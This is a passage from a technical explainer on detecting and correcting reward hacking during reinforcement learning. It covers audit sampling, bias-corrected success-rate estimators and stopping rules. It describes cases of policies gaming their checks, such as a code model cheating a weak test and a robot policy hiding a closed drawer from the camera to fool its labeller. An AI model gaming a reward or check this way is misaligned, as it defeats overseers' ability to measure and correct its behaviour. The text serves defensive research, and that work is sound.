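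Audits can also correct the rewards, but then the choice of rollouts matters more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a small language model on programming problems with a weak test that it could cheat. They checked about a third of the accepted programs with a stronger test and penalized any cheating it caught. When they chose the programs at random, the model was still cheating in 46% to 56% of its attempts at the end of training, about the same as with no audits (53%). When they started with problems where the weak test had accepted the fewest attempts, cheating fell to almost zero with about half as many checks.

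This order works because GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, compares attempts at the same problem. An attempt gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one of 16 that the weak test accepts, but only 0.56 if the test accepts 12 of them. An undetected cheat therefore has the most influence on training when few other attempts pass. The order is not enough if too few programs are checked. With checks on only a tenth of accepted programs, cheating remained at 40% and 45% in two runs.

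The experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* assume that the stronger test is always right. If a human auditor has a blind spot, corrected rewards can train the policy to exploit it, and the audited success rate will still look good. Checking some of the audited rollouts with a sensor or a different camera would partly guard against this.

### Correcting the success rate

A small audited sample can also correct the success rate that the VLM reports. Rearranging the earlier formula for the average reward gives the true success rate from q, the share of all attempts that the labeller accepts, and from T and F, its acceptance rates for successes and failures:

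p = (q − F) / (T − F)

Take the earlier labeller, with T = 0.90 and F = 0.36. If it accepts 45% of the attempts, the estimated success rate is 0.09/0.54, or about 17%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval for this estimate. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its variance is

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²T(1 − T)/m₁ ] / (T − F)²

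where n is the number of new attempts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes used to measure F and T. With 800 new attempts and 100 of each outcome, the margin is 16 points either way. The VLM can label thousands more attempts, but that shrinks only the first term. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a similar warning about a comparison of language-model responses, where 48 human-checked examples per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

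A different method is better if the auditor can check a random sample of the fresh rollouts. It is called prediction-powered inference, and it subtracts the VLM's average error in the audited sample:

p = (average VLM label on the other rollouts) − (average of VLM label minus true outcome in the audited sample)

Suppose the VLM accepts 45% of 800 unaudited rollouts. In a random audit of 200 more, it accepts 92, but only 34 really succeeded. Its labels are too high by (92 − 34)/200 = 0.29 on average, so the estimate is 0.45 − 0.29 = 0.16. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method is more precise than the first in large samples. They also analyse a version that gives the VLM's labels less weight when they are noisy. Here are all the estimates for the example, each of the corrected ones based on 200 human labels:

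| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| VLM labels without correction | 45% | ±3 points |
| Correction from T and F, measured earlier | 17% | ±16 points |
| Subtracting the average error | 16% | ±8 points |
| The 200 audited rollouts alone | 17% | ±5.2 points |
| Audited rollouts plus weighted VLM labels | 17% | ±4.8 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is far from the truth. The table also shows that this VLM's labels are so noisy that they add almost nothing to the audit. If the VLM recognised 95% of successes and 95% of failures, the last margin would be about 3.4 points, as narrow as that of a purely human audit of 460 rollouts.

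Tests on real models support the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues compared the T-and-F correction with direct human labelling for 56 judge-model pairs. The correction needed fewer human labels for only 6 pairs on text questions and for none on questions with images. With one judge that was 84% accurate, the correction would have needed four times as many human labels as direct labelling. The model being judged was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have been nearly as accurate.

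The subtraction method also works with other imperfect measurements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a few paired real and simulated trials to correct the results of many more simulated trials.

Each correction depends on an assumption that training can break. Lee and colleagues point out that the T-and-F formula stays valid when the success rate changes, as long as T and F stay the same. But a policy that exploits the labeller raises F. Suppose the policy still succeeds in 5% of attempts, but half of its failures now hide the closed drawer from the camera, which raises F to 0.66. The labeller then accepts 67% of attempts, and the formula with the old F estimates a success rate of 58%. Subtracting the average error avoids this problem if the audited rollouts come from the current policy.

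### Deciding when to stop

At each checkpoint, the researcher should plot audited success beside the reward the labeller predicts. A widening gap between them is a sign that the labeller's errors are getting worse, but a gap alone is not alarming. With the example labeller, a policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts has an average reward of 0.39, a gap of 34 points. If the error rates stay the same, the gap shrinks to 13 points when the policy succeeds in half of its attempts.

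In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model's training score and an independent score rose together until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31%. The independent score then fell while the training score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 points to 44. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The stopping rule therefore needs a limit on the fall in audited success as well as on the gap, because success can fall even when the reward doesn't rise.

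The limits for stopping training have to allow for chance. An audit of 100 random rollouts has a margin of error of about 10 points when half succeed, and the difference between two such audits has a margin of about 14. A rule that stopped training after a 5-point drop would therefore interrupt many healthy runs. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. A workable rule might be to take a second sample when success falls 15 points below its best level or the gap widens by 15 points, and to stop if the second sample agrees. Fixing these limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad audit when the reward curve is rising.

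Stopping at a clear peak in success has some theoretical support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of a flawed reward gets stronger. If success has risen and then fallen, more optimisation of the same kind should not raise it again. The theorem covers policies that differ only in one strength setting, so success in a real training run can change direction more than once.

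Checks also have to start early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal language model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose.

Monitoring the success rate alone is not enough, since in *CriticHack* it rose along with wrong-drawer failures. Each known type of failure needs its own count and limit. Even then, an audit of 100 random rollouts has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts, which is another reason to watch the highest-scored attempts.

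Saving rollouts from every checkpoint helps researchers trace when a shortcut develops. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the start and end of training can confuse the point when a shortcut becomes obvious with the point when it first appears. Researchers can use the rollouts in between to find the last policy from before the shortcut spread. They can resume training from that policy, but only after changing the labeller or the reward, because otherwise the same errors would probably lead the policy back to the same shortcut.
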